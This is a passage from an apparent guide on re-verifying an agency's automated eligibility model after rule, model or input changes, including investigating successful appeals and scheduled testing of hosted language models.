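| Change | Existing proof | Existing random sample |
|---|---|---|
| The rules approve fewer people, and nobody new | Still holds, because M already approves everyone who remains eligible | Recalculate the limit using only the cases that are still eligible |
| The rules approve anyone new | Repeat it for the new R | Add cases from the newly eligible group |
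| The agency retrains, compresses or replaces M | Repeat it | Draw a new sample |
| New forms, document readers or preprocessing | Holds for M, but check the inputs again | Draw a new sample |
| A different mix of applicants | Still holds if they are within the proven ranges | Draw a new sample |

The agency should also investigate when someone whom R approves wins an appeal, even if it has a proof. The successful appeal means that at least one of the proof's assumptions failed or that the verifier made a mistake. The agency should find out which, then look for other applicants with the same problem, because people who were wrongly denied do not always appeal.

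If the agency cannot see changes to M, as with a language model that a provider hosts, it also needs to test M on a fixed schedule. How often it tests should depend on how much harm it is willing to risk between tests. If 2,000 eligible people apply each week, a fault that wrongly denies 5% of them affects 100 people a week and could affect about 1,300 between quarterly tests.
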